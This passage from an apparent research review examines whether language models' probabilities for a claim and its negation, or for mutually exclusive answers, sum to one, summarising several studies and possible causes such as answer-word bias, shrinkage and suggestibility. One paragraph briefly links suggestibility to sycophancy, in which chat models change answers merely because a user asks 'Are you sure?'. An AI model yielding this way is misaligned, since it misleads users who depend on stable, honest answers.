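| Gemma | 66.2 | 62.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 52.9 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 56.0 | 61.0 |

No readout was best for every model. Arguments improved the results for Llama 3 and worsened them for Gemma, while step-by-step reasoning changed little. For the two OpenAI models, a fourth readout averaged the five most likely numbers, weighted by their token probabilities. It gave 54.9 percent for GPT-4o mini and 58.0 percent for GPT-4o, close to the direct results.

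These small differences are compatible with the large gap between Qwen's two readouts, because all four methods start from numbers that the model writes or is about to write. The fourth method uses the token probabilities of numbers, whereas the first-token readout in the Qwen experiment uses those of "yes" and "no".

The failure rates are also far above the 11.9 percent for Qwen's written probabilities, probably partly because the models were older and most were small. The claims were also harder to score coherently because they were uncertain and the prompt encouraged moderate probabilities, which leave more room for small violations than answers of 0.95 and 0.05 do. Freedman and Toni do not report the direction of the violations or a comparison with paraphrases, so their figures cannot show whether the models leaned towards "true" or how much of the problem was sensitivity to wording.

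### Negation compared with rewording

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) includes the paraphrase control that the experiment with Jev lacked, though with small models and an unusual kind of prompt. Imel and Qi study simulations of public opinion in which every agent is a language model. Each agent sees its own previous probability for a claim and the probabilities its neighbours reported, then gives a new one. For the complementary query, they replace the claim with its opposite and each probability p with 1 − p. The two queries contain the same information, so the two answers should sum to one.

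The main test used 24 invented situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B all failed it. Their violations were two to ten times as large as the change that paraphrasing produced, so sensitivity to wording alone does not explain them. But when the prompt included a record of which outcome had occurred, Qwen's two answers summed to exactly one in 215 of 288 pairs.

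Random variation did not cause the violation either. In a follow-up on six of the situations, again with the record visible, Imel and Qi drew 80 answers to each query and averaged them. Llama's violation was still 0.168, compared with 0.200 when the software always chose the most likely token.

Most of these pairs contained no "not", since the opposite of "the token is red" was "the token is blue". When an explicit denial replaced the second claim, violations increased for Qwen and Llama but decreased for Gemma. Misreading "not" can increase violations, but these models also produce violations in pairs that don't contain the word.

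Imel and Qi also tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real claims rated by fact-checkers, along with their negations. The average absolute deviation per pair was 0.326, and the average signed deviation was +0.187. This lean towards "true" came almost entirely from claims that fact-checkers had found supported, where the signed deviation was +0.349. For refuted claims, it was only +0.025 because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the average absolute deviation was still 0.287.

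The prompt can also change whether a model's answers to a claim and its negation sum to more or less than 1. On 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's paired answers summed to 1.18 on average. When the experimenters put the original source text back into the prompt, the average fell to 0.89.

These figures may be imperfect measures of credence. Some negations of the real claims differ from the originals in tense or in how definite they are. Every prompt also contained several other probabilities, and a small model may partly copy or average those instead of judging the claim.

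### Two apparent passes

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small language models' credences in a sentence and its negation summed to one. They trained 60 T5 models from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, R for "less than" and S for "greater than". To measure a model's credence in "a R b", they hid the middle symbol and took the probability the model gave to R. The negation is "a S b", because no two objects in this language are equal.

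This result has the same weakness as comparing "true" and "false" within one truth query. Both credences come from the same text with the same symbol hidden, so they are two entries in a single probability distribution. They sum to one once the model has learned that only R or S can fill the gap. Comparing "a R b" with "b R a" would have been a better test, because "b R a" also contradicts "a R b" but the model has to score it from a different text.

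The models did worse on rules that compare different texts. They violated the product rule, and some failed more than 15 percent of the checks based on transitivity (if a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c). Further training on text the models had generated reduced both kinds of error but had no effect on the sums for negations, which were already correct.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) repeats a psychological experiment in which participants judged Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances in several states shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state. Its instructions were to give its first impression as a whole number from 0 to 100 and to answer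 as if the election result were still unknown.

The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates in a state differed from one by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the human participants. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so the smallest possible error was 0.01, and at most seven of its 1,659 pairs can have failed to sum to one.

However, GPT-5's prompt always contained its seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about one candidate in a state came before those about the other, so when GPT-5 reached the second candidate, it could still see its answer for the first and could subtract that number from 100. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking about an event and its complement together reduces incoherence, so this design may have made GPT-5's answers more coherent.

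The paired claims were mutually exclusive alternatives rather than a claim and its negation, since "Trump wins Ohio" and "Biden wins Ohio" would both be false if a third candidate won. A third candidate was so unlikely to win that the two probabilities should sum to almost exactly one, but the questions contained no "not" that GPT-5 could have misread.

The experiment shows that GPT-5 keeps its answers consistent when it can see them. Seeing both questions together does not guarantee this, since the human participants judged both candidates in the same block of questions and their answers were still far from consistent. GPT-5's estimates favoured Trump by 84 percentage points in Montana and Biden by 39 points in Michigan, so it did not achieve consistency by giving every candidate an even chance. Knowledge of the result does not explain the consistency either, because a repeat with 100 of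 the roles and unnamed candidates in 2028 showed no significant difference in how well the pairs summed to one.

Imannezhad and colleagues argue that coherence depends on how a model generates its probabilities and should depend little on how many earlier answers are in its context. They did not vary the number of earlier answers, so their data cannot support the second claim. Li and colleagues cite the result as a sign that other models may be more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B. That may well be true, but the evidence would be much stronger if GPT-5 had judged explicit denials in separate sessions.

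### Newer frontier models

Forecasts by GPT-5.1, a later model in the same series, were much less coherent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that the average squared violation for negations was 0.047 in the model's initial forecasts. The average miss is at most the square root of that, about 0.22, and is probably smaller because squaring gives more weight to large misses. When GPT-5.1 received its initial probabilities together, along with the constraints they should satisfy, the violation fell to zero. This is further evidence that a model can make its inconsistent answers consistent when it sees them side by side.

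*Latent Coherence* reports better results for separate queries. It tested seven models, asking each question in a separate call. When probabilities should have summed to one, the median error was 0.000 for GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 0.003 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.020 for GLM 5.3, the worst model. Saturation cannot explain these small errors, because the experiment used only questions whose correct probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9.

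These figures still do not establish that the models handle negation consistently, for two reasons. First, they combine negation pairs with sums over other sets of alternatives, and a median can be zero even if almost half of the checks fail. Second, the prompts supplied the relevant evidence, such as a table of counts or a source's track record, and many gave every number needed to calculate the answer. Two separate calls that do the same calculation correctly will agree, whether or not the model has stable credences about questions it cannot calculate. On the related rule that was the study's main focus, the models were generally less coherent when the evidence came in words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

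Frontier models seem to handle "not" fairly reliably when they give a verdict, though consistent verdicts do not guarantee coherent probabilities. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers of "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined" across reformulated questions. Models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered negated questions consistently in 92.3 to 99.1 percent of cases. GPT-5.4's consistency fell from 98.6 percent with reasoning off to 92.3 percent with reasoning set to high.

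## Measured results for mutually exclusive answers

When a language model scores mutually exclusive answers in separate queries, the scores usually sum to more than 1. The average excess ranges from 0.14 for three fixed labels to about 5 for open questions with many candidate answers. With Qwen3.8-27B's first-token readout, however, the scores for three labels sum to 0.71 on average.

### Totals over a fixed list of options

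Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects. Every prompt listed all four options before asking about one of them, so a coherent model's four scores would sum to 1. They tested six models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They obtained scores in three ways, from P(True), from a percentage between 0 and 100, and from a phrase ranging from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number.

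Averaged over the six models, the total exceeded 1 with every readout. It ranged from roughly 1.35 to 2.43 when the answer appeared in the user's message, and from 1.98 to 3.15 when it was presented as the model's own earlier reply.

P(True) had the lowest total in both cases, 1.35 and 1.98. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give only the ranges, but no other way of matching methods to these totals fits their other results. P(True) rose by 0.158 per option for a model's own answers, or 0.63 over four options, which is the difference between 1.35 and 1.98. The totals for percentages and phrases rose by 0.72 and 1.07, so neither could start at 1.35 or more and end as low as 1.98. By the same reasoning, percentages had the highest totals, 2.43 and 3.15.

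The experimenters compared the model's probabilities for all the possible percentages, corrected them for the model's general preference for some answers over others, and chose the percentage with the highest corrected probability. The totals might be different if the models wrote the percentages freely.

Totals for a model's own answers are weaker evidence of incoherence than totals for answers in the user's message. A model normally gives the answer it rates highest, so its having given an answer is some reason to trust that answer. Each of the four queries then contains evidence for a different option, so even a coherent model could have a total above 1. An answer in the user's message carries less of this evidence, so 1.35 is the fairer figure for P(True). Presenting the answers as the model's own also raised the totals for GPT-5.2, not just for small open models, by 0.30 for P(True),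 0.45 for percentages and 0.89 for phrases.

The averages also hide large differences between models, and Llama 3.1 70B came close to passing. This follows from its expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting the scores into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin. One option in four is correct, so the average score should be 0.25, and it can differ from 0.25 by at most the calibration error. The average total over four options can therefore differ from 1 by at most four times that error. For Llama 3.1 70B's P(True), with the answer in the user's message, the error was 0.022, so the average total was between 0.91 and 1.09. When the answers appeared as the model's own, the total rose by 0.44, to about 1.4.

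The same calculation gives an average total within 0.09 of 1 for Gemma 3 4B before it was trained as a chat assistant. But that model's scores were nearly useless. Their Brier score was 0.188, about the same as the 0.1875 from giving every option 0.25.

Li and colleagues added up the scores for their three labels on each item. Jev's scores summed to 1.14 on average and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores summed to 0.71 on average and to less than 1 on 132 items.

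Qwen's written probabilities for the three answers should add up to 1, but they totaled about 0.91 on ChaosNLI and 1.22 on PubMedQA. These opposite errors partly cancel in the overall average, which was only 0.009 above the required 1/3 and implies a total of about 1.03.

Jev's average error was 0.141 for the three labels and 0.064 for negation pairs. Li and colleagues compare this with support theory, an account of human judgment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler. It predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to about 1, while their probabilities for three or more exhaustive alternatives sum to more than 1. Most of the difference in Jev's errors arises because its average score for a single label was 0.380 instead of 0.333, and this excess of 0.047 counts once toward the error for a negation pair but three times toward the error for a set of three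 labels.

Li and colleagues also ran a test that does not require the list to be exhaustive. They asked whether the label was either of two named labels. The score for "either" should equal the sum of the two labels' separate scores, but Jev's was 0.137 too low on average. The absolute error was 0.138 for Jev and 0.158 for Qwen's first-token readout, so Jev's large advantage on negation pairs almost disappeared in this test.

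### Totals over answers the model generates

Open questions don't list options, so experimenters have to supply the alternatives. Matta and colleagues took them from the model's own repeated answers to questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answered each question 16 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Each group's score was the average of its members' scores.

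The average misses can be as large as 4.13 with first-token scores and 5.06 with verbalized scores because each group can score up to 1, so a total can reach 16 if all the answers differ. For example, if the 16 answers to a question about a founding date name seven different years, and the model gives each year 0.95 when asked about it alone, the total is 6.65. Any total above 5 requires at least six incompatible answers.

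Grouping errors could have inflated the totals, because splitting one answer into two groups counts its score twice. Matta and colleagues cite audits in which similar methods grouped about 94 percent of answers correctly. At that rate, such errors could add roughly 1 to a total, but not 4 or 5.

The gap between 4.13 and 5.06 may not be entirely due to the readout. For the verbalized score, the experimenters continued the conversation in which the model had just answered and asked how likely its guess was to be correct. For the first-token score, they used a new prompt with a "proposed answer". The two prompts therefore also differ in whose answer the model is judging, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed that this difference alone can raise scores.

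Matta and colleagues repeated the verbalized test on 200 questions with other models.

| Model | Average miss | Standard deviation across questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.57 | 2.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 6.74 | 5.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.98 | 4.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.31 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.50 | 4.18 |

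Model size does not explain the ranking. Small and medium models are among the models with the largest misses, and the largest Llama and the two smallest are among those with the smallest misses. Llama 3.3 70B's low figure need not mean its credences are more coherent. A model that gives the same answer all 16 times has only one group, so its total cannot exceed 1 however overconfident it is.

Scoring each answer by how often it appears guarantees that the scores sum to 1. If 8 of the 16 answers are 1912, 5 are 1915 and 3 are 1920, the scores are 8/16, 5/16 and 3/16. They sum to 1 because every answer belongs to exactly one group, which would be true even if the model picked years at random. Matta and colleagues therefore treat this result as a baseline, not a success. The same frequencies broke a different probability rule on 31.0 percent of two-step questions, because the model was more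 confident about the whole question than about the second step when given the first step's answer.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin give examples of how such totals arise. When asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and gave that answer a P(True) of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb, a stash of drugs and a jar of pickled gherkins, and 0.99 to a jar of pickles. The scores for all ten answers sum to 7.83. Weighting the scores to account for repeated and compatible answers, so that the two jars count as roughly one answer, reduces the total to 5.91.

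GPT-4.1 did worse on a question about how many years a Tunisian religious official had served. The experimenters had it list ten candidate answers, which were the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and then asked for a percentage for each one separately. GPT-4.1 gave eight of them 100 percent, including the correct answer, 3, and the other two 80 percent, for a weighted total of 9.56.

### High totals and wrong answers

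The model was probably guessing in both of these examples. To test whether high totals generally accompany wrong answers, Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran a preliminary study with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They generated ten candidate answers to each question with beam search, which keeps track of the most probable word sequences and so produces distinct answers the model is likely to give. They measured P(True) for each candidate in a separate query, so the total for a question could range from 0 to 10.

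The expected totals depend on why the model gets questions wrong. If it gives all ten candidates low scores when it lacks the relevant information, totals will be near 0 for questions it gets wrong and near 1 for those it gets right. If its errors come from firm misconceptions, it will give one wrong answer nearly all the probability, and totals will be similar in both groups. Wang and Stengel-Eskin expected higher totals for questions the model gets wrong because they hypothesized that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever a query proposes.

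Their results mostly fit that hypothesis. Some questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong had totals near 0, as they would if the model detected gaps in its knowledge. But others had very high totals, and the mean and median totals were both higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The same pattern appeared with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and with claims from generated biographies.

A total is still a crude warning sign. Many questions the model got right also had totals above 1, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute to educated guesses that happened to be correct. A very low total is also a bad sign, because the model gave little probability even to its main answer. The study compares the two distributions but does not report how many errors a cutoff on the total would catch.

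Part of the difference could also come from the candidates rather than from the model's tendency to accept them. On an easy question, many of the most probable answers may be variants of one answer, which the weights count as little more than one. A hard question is likely to produce more answers that conflict, so the total can be higher. A total above 1 would still be inconsistent, but the gap between right and wrong answers would be a less direct measure of how readily the model accepts false claims.

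### Why the totals differ so much

The four experiments used different sets of claims, which accounts for much of the range in their results.

| Study | Claims per question | Origin of the claims | Must one be true? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 | Fixed labels | Yes | Average totals of 0.71 and 1.14 |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | 4 | Exam options | Yes | Average totals from 1.35 to 3.15 |
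| Wang and Stengel-Eskin | 10 | The model's most probable answers | No | Higher totals for wrong answers |
| Matta and colleagues | Up to 16 | The model's sampled answers | No | Average misses of 4.13 and 5.06 |

When each query shows only one answer, as in the experiments with generated answers, its score cannot depend on how many other answers the experimenter tests, so each extra answer can raise the total but never lower it. The number of options also matters when the prompt lists them all. Jev's average score per label was 0.38, and the average P(True) per exam option in the user's message was lower, at 0.34. The exam total was still further above 1, because a total of 1 requires an average of 0.25 over four options and 0.33 over three labels.

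Extra answers add little to the total if the model rates them implausible. In the cello question, "A pair of binoculars" scored only 0.01. People choose exam options and labels, and a model can often identify some of them as wrong. Beam search and repeated sampling instead select answers that the model is likely to produce, which tend to score high. Totals from these answers are a hard test of whether a model can choose among its own likely answers, but they overstate the probability it would give to false answers picked at random.

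The results also depend on the readout. In each of the three studies that compared readouts across a whole dataset, verbalized probabilities gave higher totals or larger misses than first-token probabilities. For the exam options in the user's message, the totals were 2.43 with verbalized probabilities and 1.35 with first-token probabilities. For Qwen3.8-27B's labels they were about 1.03 and 0.71, so the higher total was closer to 1. A readout that tends to give higher numbers makes a model look less coherent when its scores are already too high and more coherent when they are too low.

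A total below 1 is incoherent only if one of the claims has to be true. Qwen3.8-27B's total of 0.71 is incoherent because the prompt said that exactly one of the three labels applied. Sampled answers may all be wrong, so their total can be below 1 without being incoherent. In the test by Matta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B's total differed from 1 by exactly 1.00 on every question. The model answered none of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0, so it must have given every answer a probability of 0. Matta and colleagues count this as a violation, on the grounds that exactly one of all possible answers is correct. But the total covers only the answers the model produced, and a coherent model can be certain that all of those are wrong.

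## What produces the violations

Jev's scores for three mutually exclusive labels add up to more than 1, while Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores for the same labels add up to less than 1, so no single fault explains both results. A model may favour one answer word, accept any claim it is asked about, make noisy estimates, mishandle negated wording, or use "no" to mean "not established". These faults would cause different errors across statement-negation pairs, sets of alternatives and wordings, so the existing data can rule out some of them for particular models.

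### A lean towards "yes" or "no"

The simplest error is a fixed amount added to every score. Suppose a model adds b_s to its score for any plain claim and b_n to its score for any negated one. The scores for a claim and its negation then sum to 1 + b_s + b_n, and the scores for K mutually exclusive and exhaustive claims sum to 1 + K × b_s.

Li and colleagues measured these leans without using the right answers. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so a coherent model's scores for the three labels average 1/3 and its scores for the three denials average 2/3. Its scores for statements of the form "either Y or Z", which deny X without the word "not", also average 2/3. The table shows how far each average was from its coherent value.

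| Claim in the question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 1/3 | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| The label is not X | 2/3 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 2/3 | −0.043 | −0.232 | Not asked |

For Jev, the signed deviation on negation pairs is 0.047 + 0.007 = 0.054, and the excess across three labels is 3 × 0.047 = 0.141. These figures have to agree because averages add up however much the errors vary from item to item, so their agreement is not evidence that the lean is the same for every item.

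Jev's scores for the three labels summed to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items, so the direction of the error was very stable, but its size varied. Jev's scores for a claim and its negation summed to about 1.13 when the claim's score was within 0.2 of 0.5, and to about 1.01 when it was at least 0.4 away from 0.5. Its scores for denials were 0.029 too high on ChaosNLI and 0.029 too low on PubMedQA. A general preference for "yes" would also have raised the scores for "either Y or Z", which were too low.

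Jev's lean is stronger when its scores are uncertain. Its violation shrank as confidence rose even when measured in log-odds, from 0.64 to 0.24. A smaller change in the scores alone would not show this, because a fixed lean that acts on log-odds would also change uncertain scores most. For example, adding 0.5 to the log-odds moves a score of 0.50 to 0.62 but a score of 0.95 only to 0.97.

Many other models are biased toward one answer word. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". In one question, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model must judge whether it is true that he might be there. Replacing "true" with "false" reverses the correct answer, so a model that always answers "yes" fails every question whose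 answer is "no". Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its accuracies on the two kinds of question. Only 9 models beat chance. Most were systematically biased toward "yes" or "no", and the direction differed between models.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports that five models leaned towards "no" on English questions about legal texts but showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. A neutral version of each question offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked either whether the model agreed that the first option was right or whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

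Four of the five models lean towards "yes" when "Do you agree" and "Do you disagree" are treated as a negation pair. Without a lean either way, the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions would add up to 100 percent. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 38 percent of the "Do you agree" questions and 92 percent of the "Do you disagree" questions, a total of 130 percent. The totals were 120 to 128 percent for three other models and 98 percent for GPT-4o. Braun found a lean towards "no" by comparing the number of "no" answers to the disagreement question with how often the models chose the second option in the neutral version, although "no" to that question stands for the first option.

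All five models chose the first option less often in every English yes-or-no version than in the neutral one, whether rejecting it meant answering "no" or "yes". The neutral version listed that option first, which may have led the models to choose it more often there.

### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the word suggestibility for a model's tendency to accept whatever a query proposes when it knows little about the subject. They describe it with a multiplier:

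score of claim c = m × credence in claim c.

They assume that m is about the same for all the rival answers to one question, since the model judges them from the same knowledge. The underlying credences in a partition sum to 1, so the scores sum to m. If only three birth years are possible and a model gives 0.6 to each, m is 1.8 and the underlying credence in each year is 1/3.

Such scores can be rational, because each query gives the model different evidence: someone stated that particular claim. Suppose a model considers ten birth years equally likely, and people are six times as likely to ask about a given year if it is the right one. Being asked about a year multiplies its odds by six, from 1/9 to 6/9, and raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.40. The ten scores then sum to 4, although each is a correct application of Bayes' rule. If the model had instead started with 0.99 for one year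 and split the remaining 0.01 evenly among the others, the total would be only 1.06. The excess is therefore much larger when the model is ignorant than when it knows the answer, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin suppose, even though it trusts the person asking equally in both cases.

A benchmark that asks about every option in turn provides no such evidence, but a model that sees only one query has no information about the others. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also connect suggestibility to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. Such models often change an answer when a user merely asks "Are you sure?". Wang and Stengel-Eskin think training models to follow users' preferences could plausibly lead the models to accept claims they cannot refute.

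The best evidence for suggestibility is that total confidence tends to be higher on questions the model gets wrong. Suggestibility would also explain why GPT-4.1 gave 100 percent confidence to eight different lengths for one official's term of office. Jev tends to say "yes" to both sides of a pair mainly when it is unsure, which is also consistent with suggestibility.

The multiplier fits Jev poorly. If m applied equally to every claim about an item, negation pairs and sets of three labels would have the same total, but Jev's totals were 1.054 for the pairs and 1.141 for the sets. The score for "either Y or Z" would also equal the sum of the separate scores for Y and Z, but it was 0.137 lower.

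If the separate scores were just the model's credences times m, dividing them by their total would make them match its answers to Li and colleagues' multiple-choice question about which of the three labels applies. For Jev, the division raised the average disagreement from 0.091 to 0.096. For Qwen's first-token scores, it lowered the average from 0.131 to 0.085, so a common multiplier accounts for part of that disagreement. However, Qwen's multiplier would have to be below 1, the opposite of what suggestibility would produce.

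### Noise and shrinkage

Random noise cannot explain Jev's violations, which are about five times its noise floor and lean in one direction.

Noise matters more for some of the models in *Latent Coherence*. The paper mainly tests the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities under each possible state of some hidden factor, such as whether a news source is careful or careless, weighted by how likely each state is. *Latent Coherence* asked some of the questions in three wordings and measured how much of each violation persisted across them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average violation, 0.26 on the log-odds scale. The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was too small to distinguish from zero. (The persistent part can exceed the average because it is a root mean square over a subset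 of the questions.) Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's violations a good deal and Gemini's much less.

A consistent bias in one direction does not explain the persistent errors either, since it accounted for at most a sixth of their mean square in six of the seven models. These results concern the law of total probability, and the same models did well on simple sums, so failed negation pairs may have different causes.

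Sampling can also produce errors with a direction. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, in *Bayesian Inference Causes Incoherence in Human Probability Judgments*, suggest that the brain does not store probabilities but estimates them from samples. In their model, the Bayesian sampler, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit the claim, and allows for the smallness of the sample by combining the count with a prior expectation. With a symmetric prior, this works like adding a imaginary cases in which the claim is true and a in which it is false. If θ is the underlying probability, the average estimate is

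(Nθ + a) / (N + 2a).

This pulls every estimate towards 0.5. In a negation pair, one estimate rises by as much as the other falls, so the average sum remains 1. For K exclusive and exhaustive claims, the average sum is

1 + (K − 2) × a / (N + 2a).

With five samples and a = 1, three equally likely labels each receive a score of 0.381, for a total of 1.14. Jev's averages were almost exactly the same. These settings also give 0.619 for "either Y or Z", and Jev's average was 0.624. One mechanism therefore explains why scores are too high on single labels and too low on disjunctions. Neither a lean towards "yes" nor suggestibility can explain both.

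A pull towards 0.5 does not fully explain Jev's scores. "Not X" should also average 0.619, but it averaged 0.674, so something else must raise the scores for questions with "not". Those settings also rule out any score below 1/7, but a few of Jev's scores were as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.99, so the pull would have to be weak on easy items and strong on hard ones.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested for this pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair they asked separately about the single events and about combinations with "and", "or" and "not". They then combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, such as

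P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

Shrinkage adds the same constant, a/(N + 2a), to every estimate, so the constants cancel only when an expression has as many plus signs as minus signs. All four models' estimates followed this pattern, as people's judgments do. Balanced expressions averaged about zero, those with one extra plus sign were too high, and those with two extra were further off. Larger models had smaller deviations. Repeated answers to the same question varied most when their average was near 0.5, as the sampler also predicts.

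The results do not show that the models sample anything, because answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same deviations in the expressions, as Zhu and Griffiths point out. A rival theory of human judgment, in which people have no prior but sometimes misread a sample, fits equally well. If a person misreads each sample with probability e, the average estimate is (1 − 2e)θ + e, which is also pulled towards 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian version because predicting the next word can amount to implicit Bayesian inference. Their derivation assumes that word order carries no information, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for tokens.

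Shrinkage also cannot explain a total above K/2 for K exclusive claims, because at most it moves every score to 0.5. In the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the written percentages for four exam options totalled 2.43 on average, above the limit of 2. Qwen3-8B's ten answers about the cello case still totalled 5.91 after the adjustment for overlapping answers, above the limit of 5. Totals this high require something that pushes the scores of false claims above 0.5, such as suggestibility or a strong lean towards "yes".

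### Support theory

In the support theory that Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A against B is

support(A) / (support(A) + support(B)).

The probabilities of a claim and its negation always sum to 1 under this formula, because each is judged only against the other. With three alternatives, a person judges X against "not X", which brings less evidence to mind than a list of its parts, Y and Z, would. Suppose X, Y and Z each have a support of 1, but "not X" has only 1.6 instead of 2. The probability of X is then 1/2.6, or 0.38. When the same thing happens for Y and Z, the three probabilities total 1.15. This excess over 1 is called subadditivity. The theory also predicts an unpacking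 effect, in which replacing "not X" with "Y or Z" reminds people of the parts and raises the judged probability, here from 0.62 to as much as 0.67.

| Prediction | Jev | Qwen, first-token |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation sum to about 1 | Roughly, at 1.05 | No, at 0.74 |
| Three exhaustive labels sum to more than 1 | Yes, at 1.14 | No, at 0.71 |
| "Y or Z" scores higher than "not X" | No, lower by 0.050 | No, lower by 0.063 |

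Jev's scores are subadditive, but support theory's explanation for subadditivity seems not to apply to it. If "not X" scored too low because it doesn't name the alternatives it covers, naming them should have raised the score, but it lowered it. Shrinkage predicts the same totals as support theory for pairs and triples, but no difference between the two wordings. Jev's results contradict both theories on wording, but they contradict support theory more because the difference was the opposite of what it predicts. Qwen's first-token scores fit none of the three predictions.

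### Negated wording

Comparing "not X" with "either Y or Z" also tests whether the word "not" causes the violations. If it did, the scores for "either Y or Z" would be close to the coherent average and only those for "not X" would deviate from it. Qwen's first-token scores were further from that average without "not" (−0.232) than with it (−0.169).

Part of that difference is a measurement problem. In 30 percent of the "either" questions, Qwen put less than 0.8 of its first-token probability on "yes" and "no", perhaps because such questions prompt it to answer with a label's name. After Li and colleagues removed these cases, the average violation for a label and its "either" denial fell from 0.343 to 0.278, close to the 0.293 for "not". Qwen's readout therefore seems to handle both forms of denial poorly.

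A model might simply overlook "not" some of the time. If it does so in a fraction q of cases and its other answers are coherent, then on average

s + n − 1 = q × (2s − 1).

Qwen would have to overlook "not" about half the time to produce its average shortfall of 0.264. When a model overlooks "not", it accepts both sides of a pair if it accepts the claim, but Qwen accepted both sides in only 4 pairs and rejected both in 196. Overlooked negations can hardly explain those counts unless Qwen accepted very few claims in the first place. The formula also predicts no violation when s is 0.5, but Jev's violations were largest at about that value. Overlooked negations can't explain Qwen's written probabilities either, because they would lower the average score for "not X", which was too high by 0.046.

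Negated wording does affect other models. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 64 percentage points between plain and negated forms of equivalent questions. They also found large differences between negating with a prefix, as in "incorrect", and negating with "not", as in "not correct".

Models also often fail on negation in tests that score the words they would write next, but these tests measure something different from truth queries. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of test on 12 models that had 270 million to 14 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text. One example compares the probability of "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" with its probability after the negated phrase. Only one of the two continuations should be acceptable.

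Raw probabilities cannot directly show whether a model judges a sentence and its negation consistently, because many other sensible words could fill the same place. Asher and Bhar (2024) prove a general version of this in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. The probabilities of all strings in a single distribution sum to 1, so those of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1 if any other string is possible. A truth query avoids this problem by dividing the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false", which excludes all other words.

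Richardson and colleagues therefore raised each word's probability according to how many plausible words competed with it. If p and q are the adjusted probabilities of the two continuations, their method gives p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) as the probability that exactly one is acceptable. An example passes if this exceeds 0.5, which happens only when one of p and q is above 0.5 and the other is below it. Only 16 to 23 percent of the negation examples passed, so in the other 77 to 84 percent both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

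The word "not" cannot be the whole cause here either. Pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" contain no negation, and only 9 to 32 percent of them passed. For exclusive categories such as mammal and reptile, the pass rate was 49 to 68 percent. The results depend on the adjustment for competing words, and none of these models had the later training that teaches a chat assistant to answer questions. The results are therefore weak evidence about how Jev or a current assistant handles a truth query.

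### "No" as "not established"

A person who says "no" to "Is it true that the defendant did it?" may mean only that nobody has proved it, and could also say "no" to "Is it true that the defendant did not do it?". If a language model uses "no" this way, it will reject both a claim and its negation whenever the evidence leaves the matter open. The probabilities of the two will then sum to less than one, and the shortfall will be the probability that neither is established.

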